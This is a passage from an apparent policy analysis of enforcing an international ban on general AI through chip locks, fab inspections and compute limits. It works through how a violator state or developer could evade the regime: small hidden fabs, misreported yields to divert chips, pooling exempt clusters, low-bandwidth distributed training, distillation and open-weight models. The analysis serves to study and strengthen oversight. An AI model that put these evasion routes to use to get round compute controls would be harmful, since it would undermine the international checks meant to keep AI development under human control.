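Even who owns a fab can be unclear. *Leaving Apple, Intel, and Nvidia in the dust?* (2026) describes allegations that Huawei runs a network of 11 fabs behind state-owned front companies. Huawei denies that the network exists. Aishengna was founded in August 2023 with about $1 billion in capital, but it has no website and was almost unknown until July 2026. More than 3,000 researchers reportedly work on the EUV programme, yet the press revealed its prototype only in December 2025, months after it was finished. Intelligence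 agencies may have known much earlier, but a regime would have to convince governments that can't see each other's secret evidence.

Satellite estimates are also imprecise. Cottier and Bye give a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents for Horinger, even though they knew its location and could guess which chips it used. An error of that size could hide dozens of forbidden clusters.

A violator's fab wouldn't have to be large. Huawei's Ascend 950 processes 8-bit numbers at about half the speed of an H100, so matching 1,000 H100s would take 2,000 chips. Each chip has two pieces of processor silicon, called dies, of roughly 400 square millimetres, so the violator would need 4,000 working dies. A standard 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 140 dies. If only 30% of them worked, the violator would need about 95 wafers. The chips' memory would take at most 0.2% of the stockpile that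 Chinese firms built up.

Low and colleagues are right that competition between China and the United States depends on commercial scale. But a pilot line that would never make a profit could produce enough chips to violate a ban with a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. With a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, a violator would need about 9,500 wafers to finish a run in five months.

Countries without an advanced chip industry would struggle to build even the small fab. An immersion DUV machine costs nearly $90 million and would almost certainly have to come from ASML. The regime would probably notice a new customer, or at least the engineers who came to install and maintain the machine.

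### Member states that make their own chips

If China joined the regime, its fabs would have to install locks that restricted China itself. The United States would have to do the same with chips made on its own territory. Each government would have its own inspectors and police in its fabs, and each would have a reason to keep some unlocked chips in case the other cheated.

Outside inspectors would have to check different things for different locks. Petrie's off-switches are part of the circuits, so an unlocked version needs its own set of masks. Inspectors could keep a list of the masks and compare sample chips with the approved design. In the sealed-enclosure design, the AI chips could be ordinary ones, and a packaging plant could set some aside before sealing the rest. Inspectors would then have to follow every chip from the wafer to the sealed enclosure.

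Al Ramiah and colleagues propose production controls modelled on the rules for making medicines. Ansari expects a full system of such controls to need more engineering but no basic research. One weak point of such a system would be a fab's failure rate. If Huawei's suppliers reported that 30% of their chips worked when the true figure was 31%, they could divert about 29,000 H100-equivalents a year at Huawei's present output. Inspectors could catch this only if they also counted the failed chips and watched the fab destroy them.

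If a fab leaves out the lock, other members can withhold equipment and maintenance, as long as the fab depends on them. For example, the MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, would ban selling immersion DUV machines to leading Chinese chipmakers and maintaining the machines they already own. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese fabs have prepared by hiring outside engineers and buying spare parts on the grey market. China also requires chipmakers adding capacity to buy at least half of the equipment for it from domestic suppliers. If its fabs no longer depended on other members, China would keep installing the lock only as long as it wanted the ban. China would have much less leverage over American chips from the start, because the United States and its allies control most of the supply chain.

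### New ways to print chips

A cheaper alternative to ASML's machines would weaken the regime everywhere, not only in China. Low and colleagues reviewed the main candidates in June 2026 and found all of them at an early stage.

The American company xLight wants to generate EUV light with a particle accelerator and feed it into ASML's machines. This could make those machines more productive, but fabs would still need ASML. Tsinghua University in Beijing is working on a different accelerator, a ring 100 to 150 metres in circumference. It would replace the light source that China finds difficult to make, but a lithography machine would still need precise mirrors and other parts. The project has reportedly received funding for a test site, though Tom's Hardware described it as academic in August.

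Another American company, Substrate, is trying to build X-ray lithography machines that would compete directly with ASML's. Its success would threaten the regime most because it would create a second supplier, possibly with cheaper machines. Low and colleagues consider the plan speculative and stress the enormous gap between producing the right light and building a commercial system.

None of these methods would let someone make AI chips in a small workshop. The fab would still need tools for etching, coating, measuring and packaging, and a particle accelerator would make it larger. A more likely threat is that chipmakers get better results from older machines. Huawei plans to stack layers of processor circuits, a technique it calls LogicFolding, to reach the transistor density of a much more advanced generation without EUV. Its first AI chip made this way is due in 2030. If the technique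 works, control over EUV machines will matter less, and the regime will depend more on controlling DUV machines, which China already has.

### Whether strict controls speed up rival fabs

Some critics argue that restrictions on chips and machines push the excluded country to build its own. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) links American export controls with faster Chinese chip production. That is only a correlation, but individual companies show how restrictions could have this effect. Huawei lost access to TSMC in September 2020 and turned to supporting Chinese toolmakers. The memory maker YMTC bought about half its equipment from American suppliers before the United States restricted it in 2022, and is now moving towards fabs with mostly Chinese tools.

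Export controls also give Chinese lithography firms the customers they lacked. In 2023, a Chinese chip executive told the Financial Times that no chipmaker had dared to run a domestic lithography machine in its fab. A fab that can't buy from ASML has to try one, which gives the toolmaker the practice it needs. Liu (2026), in *China's DUV progress not the biggest threat to ASML, analysts say*, reports that China's machines did not threaten ASML's dominance unless the United States intervened.

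IFP disagrees, arguing that Huawei can't make AI chips at scale because of the controls on chipmaking equipment, and that Beijing would create demand for its own chipmakers whatever the United States sold. The second claim has some support, since SMEE was founded in 2002 and China made domestic EUV a national goal in 2015, both before the United States blocked the EUV sale.

Both views could be right, because controls seem to reduce China's output now and increase its independence later. The later effect matters more for a ban meant to last decades than for a company racing to build the next model. Ansari cites a game-theoretic model in which very strict controls speed up a rival's innovation and very loose ones let it evade them, so the best controls lie in between. The model doesn't show where that point is for AI chips. Locks could add to the pressure to build fabs, because a government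 that distrusted the keyholders would want its own even if it could buy chips freely.

EUV lithography offers the strongest case that concentration will outlast the forecasts. Canon and Nikon made lithography machines but failed to turn EUV into a commercial product. ASML needed more than a decade of expensive development, with investment from TSMC, Intel and Samsung. A country starting from nothing might well fail to catch up within 20 years, so concentration could keep most states from making their own AI chips for the length of a ban.

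China is the exception, because the compute limit stays fixed while its fabs improve. Those fabs can already make chips good enough for a forbidden run, using machines they own. Export controls can keep them behind TSMC, and cutting off maintenance would reduce their output, but if China left the regime, it could start making unlocked chips without building a new fab.

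## Would the mechanism still fit the hardware of later decades?

Even if every fab obeyed the rules, the regime would have to fit locks to chips that nobody has designed yet. Today's proposals assume processors like the H100, connected by fast links in large data centres. Over 20 years, developers may move to quite different chips, or train models on many small computers connected by the internet.

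### A new lock for every generation

Engineers have to adapt the lock to each new chip design. Each of Petrie's security blocks controls a small piece of the chip's work, so designers have to choose those pieces again whenever the circuits change. A sealed enclosure has to suit the new chip's size, heat and connections. Inspectors then need a new approved design to compare samples with, and rival governments have to verify for themselves that it contains no backdoor.

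Existing security features have changed a great deal between generations. Protected computing on Nvidia's H100 worked for only one chip at a time, and Petrie and colleagues wrote in 2025 that Nvidia had suggested its next generation would extend this protection to jobs running on several chips. Ansari describes a similar change at Intel, whose older system isolates a single program while the newer one isolates a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. An auditor who had approved the older system would still have known little about the newer one.

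Auditors would also have many designs to check. Epoch AI already keeps data on more than 180 AI chips, though some are variants of one another.

As an illustration, suppose that each new design has a 5% chance of containing a serious flaw that every auditor misses. The 5% is invented, since nobody has built enough of these locks to measure the rate. The chance that at least one of n designs has such a flaw is 1 − 0.95ⁿ:

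| Designs in 20 years | How that number could arise | Chance of at least one undetected flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | One maker with a new generation every two years | 40% |
| 20 | Two such makers | 64% |
| 50 | Five such makers | 92% |

To bring the chance for 20 designs down to 10%, auditors would have to reduce the risk per design from 5% to about 0.5%.

A flaw would not end the ban by itself, because a violator would have to find it and it would unlock only chips of that design. But a single generation can include millions of chips, and 1,000 H100s are enough to exceed the limit that Scher and colleagues propose.

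The illustration also treats the risk in each design as separate. Petrie and colleagues would like the guarantee processor to be one standard, open-source design that works with many kinds of chip. Auditors could then spend years on that one component, and only the enclosure and connections would need a new check for each chip design. But a flaw in the shared component would affect every chip that contained it.

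New designs may also start to arrive faster than anyone can audit them. Developing a chip takes about 18 months today. Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, said in 2026 that moving the company's library of basic circuits to a new manufacturing process used to take eight people about ten months, and that an AI tool running on one chip now does it overnight. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, expects AI to shorten the whole design cycle to weeks. A ban on general AI might do little to slow this, because a program that lays out circuits is a narrow tool. The regime could still forbid fabs to make unapproved designs. Chipmakers would then have to work at the auditors' pace, but they would press for quicker and shallower audits.

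### What counts as an AI chip

The regime also needs a definition of the chips that must carry a lock. American export controls rate a chip by its total processing performance:

TPP = 2 × M × b

M is the number of combined multiply-and-add operations the chip performs per second, in trillions, and b is the number of bits in each number. The formula includes a 2 because multiplying and adding are two operations. An H100 scores 15,840 with either 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, because it works twice as fast with the 8-bit ones. A maker therefore can't get a lower score by quoting a different number format.

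One American rule is more lenient with chips that score below 21,000 and have less than 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth, which is the speed at which a chip reads data from the separate memory stacks beside it. Both figures suit a chip built like the H100. Several companies now build AI chips differently, and researchers are working on more radical departures:

| Type of chip | How it works | What happens to a rule in FLOP per second | What happens to a rule in memory bandwidth |
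|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer-scale, from Cerebras | One giant chip fills a wafer that would normally yield dozens | Still works, but a rule that counts chips fails | Misses the memory on the wafer itself |
| On-chip memory, from Groq | The chip keeps the model in fast memory among its own circuits | Understates how quickly it runs a model | Gives a reading of zero |
| Hard-wired, from Taalas | The circuits fit one particular model design | Overstates its use for training other models | Has little or nothing to measure |
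| Analogue | Physical quantities such as electric currents do the sums | Needs an estimate, since there are no separate digital operations to count | Misses parameters that the chip stores where it computes |
| Optical | Light does part of the arithmetic | Needs a similar estimate | Covers only the electronic memory around the optical part |

Groq's chips show how badly a rule's definition can fail to cover powerful hardware. They move about 150 terabytes of data per second, roughly 15 times as much as Nvidia's B200, but the bandwidth half of the American rule doesn't apply to them because they have no separate memory stacks. The design is no longer niche, since Nvidia has paid $20 billion to license Groq's technology.

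A limit on links between chips would do little to restrict a wafer-scale chip, because the traffic that would normally run between dozens of chips stays on one piece of silicon. Petrie's blocks would still work on a wafer, but one with 50 times as many transistors as an H100 would need 500,000 blocks to be protected at the same density. The arithmetic in an analogue chip doesn't pass through digital logic that a block could switch off. Designers could put the blocks in the converters that turn the results back into digital form, but an attacker would then need to tamper with fewer places.

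A sealed enclosure should adapt to new kinds of chip more easily than counting would, because the guarantee processor controls what goes in and out whatever chip is inside. An analogue chip performs no FLOP to count, and if it uses far less power for the same work, as its makers hope, power readings calibrated on ordinary chips would underestimate that work. For now, small errors in analogue arithmetic make these chips better suited to running models than to training them.

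### Running agents and counting FLOP

The choice of measure already matters for ordinary chips. A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read a large part of the model from memory, so memory speed often limits the chip more than arithmetic speed does. In November 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced an Epoch AI index that rates chips by their memory and communication with other chips as well as by FLOP per second.

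In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li applied the index to chip sales and found that the world's capacity for running agents (AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps) grew 4.6-fold, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. An inspector who counted FLOP per second would have underestimated the resulting capacity for agents by nearly half. If the same gap persisted for three years, the interval at which Scher and colleagues would review their agreement, capacity for agents would have grown about 5.5 times as much as the FLOP count showed, though one year's figure is thin evidence for such a trend.

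The problem is more serious for a limit on running systems, such as Aguirre's cap of 10²⁰ FLOP per second, than for a limit on training. A chip with better memory can run more copies of a model at the same FLOP rating, whereas training depends more on arithmetic.

The line between training and running models is also blurring. In reinforcement learning, now a standard stage of training, a model produces many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and the developer adjusts the model towards the best ones. Producing the attempts takes the same kind of computation as answering customers. In INTELLECT-2, a reinforcement learning run that the company Prime Intellect spread over the internet, the machines producing attempts used four times as much compute as the machines adjusting the model, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). A regime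 that exempted chips sold only for running models could therefore exempt much of the hardware used to train a forbidden system.

Al Ramiah and colleagues considered measuring memory and connections as well, but decided against using them as the main trigger because those figures are complex and vary from system to system. They would keep them for secondary checks. That is sensible for a rule that inspectors in many countries must apply in the same way, but the simpler rule has the blind spots shown in the table. In a comment on *The case for fine grained tracking of compute for AI*, a reader proposes measuring how much information a chip can move and process, which would apply to any kind of hardware. Nobody seems to have tested this as a basis for regulation.

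### Training across distant sites

The limits on chip-to-chip networking depend on an assumption about how developers train models, and that assumption is weakening quickly. Ansari quotes Al Ramiah and colleagues, who warn that the long-term usefulness of such limits is "increasingly questionable".

Ordinary training, in which groups of chips exchange adjustments after every batch of data, is impractical over slow connections. Epoch AI calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, would take about 5,000 years if the machines exchanged full adjustments at 60 megabits per second, a typical home upload speed.

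DiLoCo, a method from 2023, lets each site train alone for many steps before it sends the others the total change to its copy of the model. Its developers went up to 500 steps between exchanges, which cuts the traffic 500-fold, with only a small loss of quality. A site can also compress what it sends.

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe a run that used both techniques to train a model with 72 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections. Each participating group trained for 30 steps between exchanges, and then sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 adjustments. Each adjustment took 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, instead of the usual 32 bits, so the compression was

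(4,096 × 32) / (64 × 14) ≈ 146

A full set of adjustments for the model would take up 288 gigabytes, but the compressed version takes up about 2. Compressing the adjustments and exchanging them only every 30 steps reduced the traffic about 4,400-fold.

The networking cap that Ansari cites from the US Commerce Department would allow 1 gigabyte per second out of each pod. At that speed, a pod could upload its adjustments in two seconds, and even at 60 megabits per second it would need little more than four minutes. Each group also has to download everyone else's adjustments, which takes longer as more groups join. Still, a cap that stopped this kind of training would have to be far below 1 gigabyte per second, and would hamper much harmless work.

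Large companies are developing similar methods for their own data centres. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) notes that developers have already trained several frontier models by combining data centres. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a newer version of DiLoCo trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, and matched the quality of single-site training. Those speeds are also below the proposed cap, which equals 8 gigabits per second. In tests that *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes, the new method ran about as fast across sites as at one site, while ordinary training was more than 10 to 20 times slower across sites. The researchers call the comparison somewhat contrived because they had not arranged extra bandwidth, as a company would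 for a large run.

Spreading a training run across many sites makes it less efficient. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight under DiLoCo loses as much quality as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. Extending that pattern suggests that, for the same quality, 30 sites would need about twice the compute of one, and 10,000 sites would need six times as much. A commercial developer would care about that penalty much more than a state that wanted to stay hidden.

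### The largest runs over the internet

A common estimate of the compute in a training run is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, the chips perform about two FLOP per parameter to calculate the model's output and about four to work out the adjustments. The formula gives these totals for four runs on computers scattered across the internet:

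| Run | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute in FLOP | Who could take part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Approved contributors |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | Approved contributors |
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | Anyone |
| Pluralis-8B (July 2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | Anyone |

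Covenant-72B appears to be the largest so far. Lidin and colleagues found that it scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a data centre on nearly twice as many tokens. The result is creditable, but Llama 2 dates from 2023, so Covenant-72B is far from the frontier.

The largest training runs conducted over the internet use about a thousandth of the compute of frontier runs. Epoch AI puts the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. In late 2025 it estimated that internet runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, and frontier runs fivefold. At those rates the gap would close in five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that this will happen so soon, because the organisers would have to attract enormous numbers of chips. For comparison, it cites Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates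 proteins and reached 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second at its peak. A training network of that size could perform about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. A network with equipment worth as much as Bitcoin's, $30 billion, could perform about 3 × 10²⁷.

The internet runs are much closer to a fixed limit. Covenant-72B used almost half of the 10²⁴ FLOP that Scher and colleagues would allow. Epoch AI estimated that its network ran at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, which would reach the limit in about 13 days if sustained. In practice, the organisers had to extend the training schedule when too few groups took part. A network the size of Folding@home would reach the same limit in about five days, but would need 13 years to reach Aguirre's cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, so volunteers mainly threaten a ban with a low limit.

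These runs also weaken the case for exempting small clusters. Each group in Covenant-72B needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, equal to about 18 H100s, just above the 16 that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored. About 60 owners of exempt clusters could pool the equivalent of 1,000 H100s without moving any chips. If the pooled chips worked 63% as efficiently as a data centre, they would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 23 days.

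The 63% comes from Pluralis-8B, which Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues trained for 40 days on 330 contributed machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards (*Agora*, 2026). The run is a small, early version of the pooling of gaming cards that worried Scher and Thiergart. Training continued as machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, and in smaller tests it worked with machines that differed tenfold in speed. The model was split into seven stages and each machine held only one, so inspectors who seized a participant's computer would find only a fragment of the model.

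For now, such projects are easy to find because they recruit strangers in public, and they rely on central services that a government could close. Avraham and colleagues ran a gatekeeper that admitted each machine, and the groups behind Covenant-72B exchanged their adjustments through the storage service of Cloudflare, an American company. A state with its own hidden sites would need neither volunteers nor Cloudflare, but it could learn from the public runs that slow links are good enough.

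Locks that work on each chip should hold up much better. An operating licence stops an unlicensed chip wherever it is. Petrie and Aarne's FLOP log travels with the data, so it would add up work across distant sites joined by a slow link just as it does inside one building, provided that every chip in the run had a guarantee processor. Gaming cards would not have one, and Petrie and colleagues list as a limitation that their design could govern only the frontier of AI.

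### Can the rules keep pace?

The best way to handle changing hardware is to fix as few numbers as possible in the silicon. FlexHEG's rules can change with each firmware update, and the authority could shorten the interval between compulsory updates when the technology was changing quickly. Petrie and colleagues also imagine rules that depend on the kind of model, such as a lower compute limit for designs that turn out to be especially risky. A regime that started by counting FLOP could later limit memory traffic instead.

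This flexibility applies only to chips that have a guarantee processor. If a maker classes a new type of chip as something other than an AI chip, the chip will not have one, and no update can reach it. The definition of an AI chip has to change before such chips go on sale, because any sold earlier join the legacy stock.

Al Ramiah and colleagues would have a panel of experts revise the thresholds regularly and let regulators act quickly on its advice. They point to the European Commission, which can update the AI Act's FLOP threshold and add new benchmarks without a full vote in Parliament. Ansari notes that the Act contains no formula for making these updates automatically. A treaty between rivals would also be harder to amend than an EU law. A state that had invested heavily in one type of chip would have a reason to resist a definition that covered that chip. A very broad definition would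 leave fewer gaps but would put locks into gaming cards and home computers.

A ban might also slow the hardware changes that the mechanism has to keep up with. The agreement Scher and colleagues propose would restrict research on more efficient AI chips, and a ban on large training runs would remove much of the reason to buy them. In the illustration, if chipmakers released a new generation every four years instead of every two, two makers would produce 10 designs in 20 years, and the chance of an undetected flaw would fall from 64% to 40%. But attackers would have twice as long to work on each design before its replacement appeared.

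The slowdown would be uneven, however, because companies would still pay for chips that run the permitted models faster and more cheaply. On-chip memory and hard-wired designs serve that market, and rules written in FLOP per second or memory bandwidth fit these chips worst. Restrictions on chip research could slow their development too, but only in the states that enforced them.

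## Would a fixed compute limit survive better algorithms?

The ban forbids generality, the ability to match people across most tasks. Even a lock that worked on every future chip could count operations but not measure generality, so the regime uses training compute as a proxy. The proxy becomes less reliable whenever someone finds a way to train an equally capable model with fewer operations.

### Why compute stands in for generality

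*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an American law journal article, explains why compute is an appealing stand-in for capability. Every developer needs compute to train a model and can estimate the amount before starting, and regulators can check it afterwards.

As compute increases, a model's loss (its error in predicting text it has not seen) falls smoothly, but its practical abilities improve less regularly. Early versions of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, scored close to zero on arithmetic, and the scores jumped at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps appear only because the tests mark answers as right or wrong, which hides gradual progress. The article argues that whether an answer is right or wrong is often what matters in practice. Either way, a regulator setting a compute limit would be guessing where a dangerous ability begins.

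The article recommends using a compute threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, with a procedure for updating it. If the threshold is set at the wrong level, some harmless models get extra paperwork and some risky ones avoid it. Under a ban, the same mistake would forbid a useful tool or permit a general AI system.

### How long a limit lasts

Efficiency gains compound, so the real value of a fixed limit grows every year:

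E = T × gⁿ

The effective compute of a training run is the number of FLOP it would have needed with the algorithms of the ban's first year. Suppose the limit is the 10²⁴ FLOP that Scher and colleagues propose. After five years, a run at the limit would have an effective compute of about 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP if algorithmic efficiency grows sixfold a year, 2.4 × 10²⁶ if it grows threefold, and 7.6 × 10²⁴ if it grows by 50%. The largest known training run, for Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Even at the slowest of these rates, a run at the limit would reach 3.3 × 10²⁷ after 20 years.

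If a dangerous system needs D FLOP with the algorithms of the first year, the limit works for ln(D/T) / ln(g) years. Nobody knows D, so the table tries several values:

| Compute a dangerous system needs with first-year algorithms | Limit lasts if g = 1.5 | If g = 3 | If g = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 11 years | 4 years | 2.6 years |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 17 years | 6 years | 4 years |
| 10²⁸ FLOP | 23 years | 8 years | 5 years |
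| 10³⁰ FLOP | 34 years | 13 years | 8 years |

The limit would last 20 years against a danger that begins at 10²⁸ FLOP only if algorithmic efficiency grew by less than about 60% a year. Aguirre's cap of 10²⁷ FLOP is much easier to enforce, but it would last less than six years against the same danger, even at the slowest growth rate in the table.

### How fast algorithms improve

The usual estimate was once a threefold gain each year. It came from data for 2012 to 2023 and covered only pretraining, the first and largest stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, found a faster rate. They put 179 models on a single capability scale using 1,324 scores from 38 standard tests, and then fitted an equation:

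C = k × ln(F) + b

In the equation C = k ln F + b, C is a model's capability, F is its training compute, k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms. The value of k was estimated from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models within each family differ in size but share a training recipe. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of about six each year (e^(0.297/0.168)).

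The sixfold figure is uncertain, mainly because k is uncertain. The Llama 2 family gives a fourfold yearly gain and Llama 3.1 gives a 20-fold gain, and the full range runs from no gain to 50-fold. Ho and colleagues also warn that the rate may depend on the size of the run, but they had too little data to test this.

On their scale, capability would still rise by about 0.3 units a year with compute held fixed, a little over half the recent pace at the frontier. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 1.05 units apart, so better algorithms alone would close a gap of that size in about three and a half years, if the ban did not slow algorithmic progress.

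A violator could progress faster than the frontier because it only has to reproduce what others have already done. Aaron Scher, one of the drafters of the MIRI agreement, measured this catch-up rate in *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* (2025). For several capability levels, he tracked the smallest amount of compute that had been enough to reach each one. That amount fell 16-fold per year for the median level and about 60-fold in a weighted average. He forecast a 20-fold drop over the following year, with an 80% range from twofold to 200-fold.

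One critic replied that the method was unreliable, since its results for single levels ranged from a twofold yearly gain to one of nearly 30,000-fold. Newer models may also score well partly because their developers tuned them to the tests. But the critic agreed that threefold was too low. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the critic expected that about 3 × 10²³ would be enough to match it a year later. If so, the compute needed to match a strong 2025 model would fall from nearly four times the MIRI limit to less than a third of it in a single year.

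Company data from late 2026 also suggest that algorithms matter more than outsiders had assumed. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated recent gains in capability. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. An anonymous user of the forum LessWrong called this very bad news for agreements that depend on verifying compute (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026). Another user pointed out that Kaplan's statement covers only most of the models, so the strongest may have used more.

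Progress may also be speeding up. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for the evaluation organisation METR, calculates that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. However, Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that capability measures showed no equivalent acceleration, and researchers disagree about why.

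All these rates come from an industry that keeps adding chips and researchers, and a ban would cut both. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

L^0.55 × R^0.45

where L is research labour and R is the compute that researchers use for experiments. If progress here means the logarithm of g, cutting research compute 27-fold would reduce g from 6 to 1.5 with the same researchers. The exponents are assumptions, so this is only a rough guide. The model also shows how AI could offset the cut. If existing AI tools made each researcher four times as productive, g would climb back to about 2.4.

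### Barnett's study of 36 improvements

Whether a ban could cut research that far depends on how much compute the research needs. Peter Barnett of MIRI studied this in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025). Barnett listed 36 pretraining improvements that Meta and DeepSeek had used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two models with detailed public documentation. For each one, Barnett added up the compute used by the experiments in its original paper and noted the speed of the hardware. Barnett then counted how many of the improvements would have fit under various caps.

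About half of the algorithmic innovations Barnett studied would have been possible if no researcher could use more total compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, and about half if nobody could use more than eight H100s. Scher and colleagues would allow clusters of up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities, twice Barnett's hardware cap.

Developing the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP of experiments on one machine. A single H100 running at 40% of its 16-bit speed could repeat them all in a little over a day.

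Nine of the 36 improvements took almost no compute to develop, because they do the same math more efficiently and researchers only had to check that they worked. Some still needed a lot of hardware for a short time. ZeRO, a method of spreading a model across many chips, needed the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments and much of the later work that confirmed an improvement in large models, so the research used more compute than they show. But researchers under a cap would adapt by stopping weak experiments early or running their chips for longer. Barnett adds that scarcity might push them towards improvements that help small training runs most, which would be the worst kind for a ban.

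The compute used in the larger experiments grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that growth continued until 2028, a typical improvement would need about 10²⁴ FLOP and 1,000 H100s, and caps at that level might slow progress. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow progress dramatically and that governments would also need legal measures.

### Improvements that work best in large models

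A count of algorithmic improvements gives a minor one the same weight as the transformer. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, looked instead at how much compute each improvement saves, and found that the most valuable ones save more in large models than in small ones. They estimate that the transformer cut the compute needed for a given result 20- to 50-fold. Mixture of experts, which sends each token through only part of the model, cut it about sevenfold.

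They also trained small models, including one with 165 million parameters. Three improvements that work at any size together cut the compute needed about 3.5-fold, while those that depend on scale gave no benefit or made the small models worse. Josephson (2025), a co-author, suggests in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that scale-dependent improvements account for perhaps 99% of the total historical gain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* likewise reports that the transformer's lead over older networks widens as models grow. If researchers can't recognise such improvements without big experiments, a compute limit would also slow the algorithmic progress that erodes it.

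For a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, this is only moderately reassuring. Sanderson and colleagues place the largest gains from mixture of experts in runs above 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of the limit. They also accept that researchers often discover scale-dependent improvements in small experiments. Barnett's figures for the transformer are an example, since its inventors could easily have done their work under a strict ban. Law-abiding developers would get only part of the benefit of such an improvement, while a violator who used their published method in a large, secret run would get all of it.

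DeepSeek's experience supports both sides. Export controls limited the chips it could get, yet it trained DeepSeek-V3 in 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta used 30.8 million hours on faster chips for a Llama model of similar quality. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figure. If it is right, limited hardware didn't prevent a large gain in efficiency. But Josephson notes that the methods behind that gain work best at scale, and DeepSeek still had thousands of chips.

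A ban would hold training compute roughly fixed, and Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, examines how much this would reduce the gains from better algorithms. In an invented example, a company spends 10²⁵ FLOP on a model in 2025 and 3 × 10²⁵ on a better one in 2026. Matching the new model with the 2025 algorithms would have taken 10²⁶ FLOP, so the apparent gain is about 3.3-fold. With only 10²⁵ FLOP, the new algorithms would have given a 2.5-fold gain. Davidson thinks the real difference is probably small. With the invented figures, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take nearly seven years to match Grok 4's effective compute at 2.5-fold a year, compared with about five at 3.3-fold.

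### Gains that the training count misses

Developers can also add capability without much additional pretraining. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, but Radar Digital reports that their scores on its capability index rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives a larger example, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning. A chip would count reinforcement learning operations like any others, but a rule that covered only the final pretraining run, as published estimates of training compute usually do, would leave them out.

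Reasoning models such as o3 also use more compute at run time, because they work through many steps before they answer. A developer can therefore trade some training compute for run-time compute. Chips could meter run-time compute, but serving customers of permitted models uses the same operations. Aguirre's limit of 10²⁰ FLOP per second for a running system would address this trade directly, but it would still allow one system to use more than 50,000 H100s at full speed.

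Fine-tuning, or training a finished model a little further on selected examples, takes much less compute than pretraining. The MIRI draft leaves runs below 10²² FLOP unrestricted. By the standard formula (six times the parameters times the tokens), that is enough to train a 70-billion-parameter model on about 24 billion more tokens. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their 16-bit speed could do this in about 18 days.

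Distillation trains a smaller model on the answers of a stronger one, so the smaller model gets some of the benefit of compute that somebody else used. Ho and colleagues removed distilled models from their data before estimating the sixfold rate, so a violator could gain from distillation in addition to that rate. Ansari lists distillation, fine-tuning and training spread across several sites as ways around a reporting threshold.

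The European Union counts the compute that developers use to generate training data, but a chip would struggle to do so. Petrie and Aarne's log records the computation behind any data that one chip sends to another. If the log of a chatbot's answer included the compute used to train the chatbot, any new model that learned from that answer would immediately exceed the limit. If the log left this out, nobody would count the chatbot's training compute. Much of the text on the internet now comes from AI models and has no log.

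People can already download the parameters of many strong models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3.1, and nobody can recall the copies. The run-time formula, assuming 16-bit numbers and 40% utilisation, gives roughly 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the Llama run, about 40 times the MIRI limit. A violator could start from such a model and use all the permitted compute to improve it. A chip could refuse to load a file that matched a known model, but changing a few parameters would defeat a simple comparison.

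### Lowering the limit

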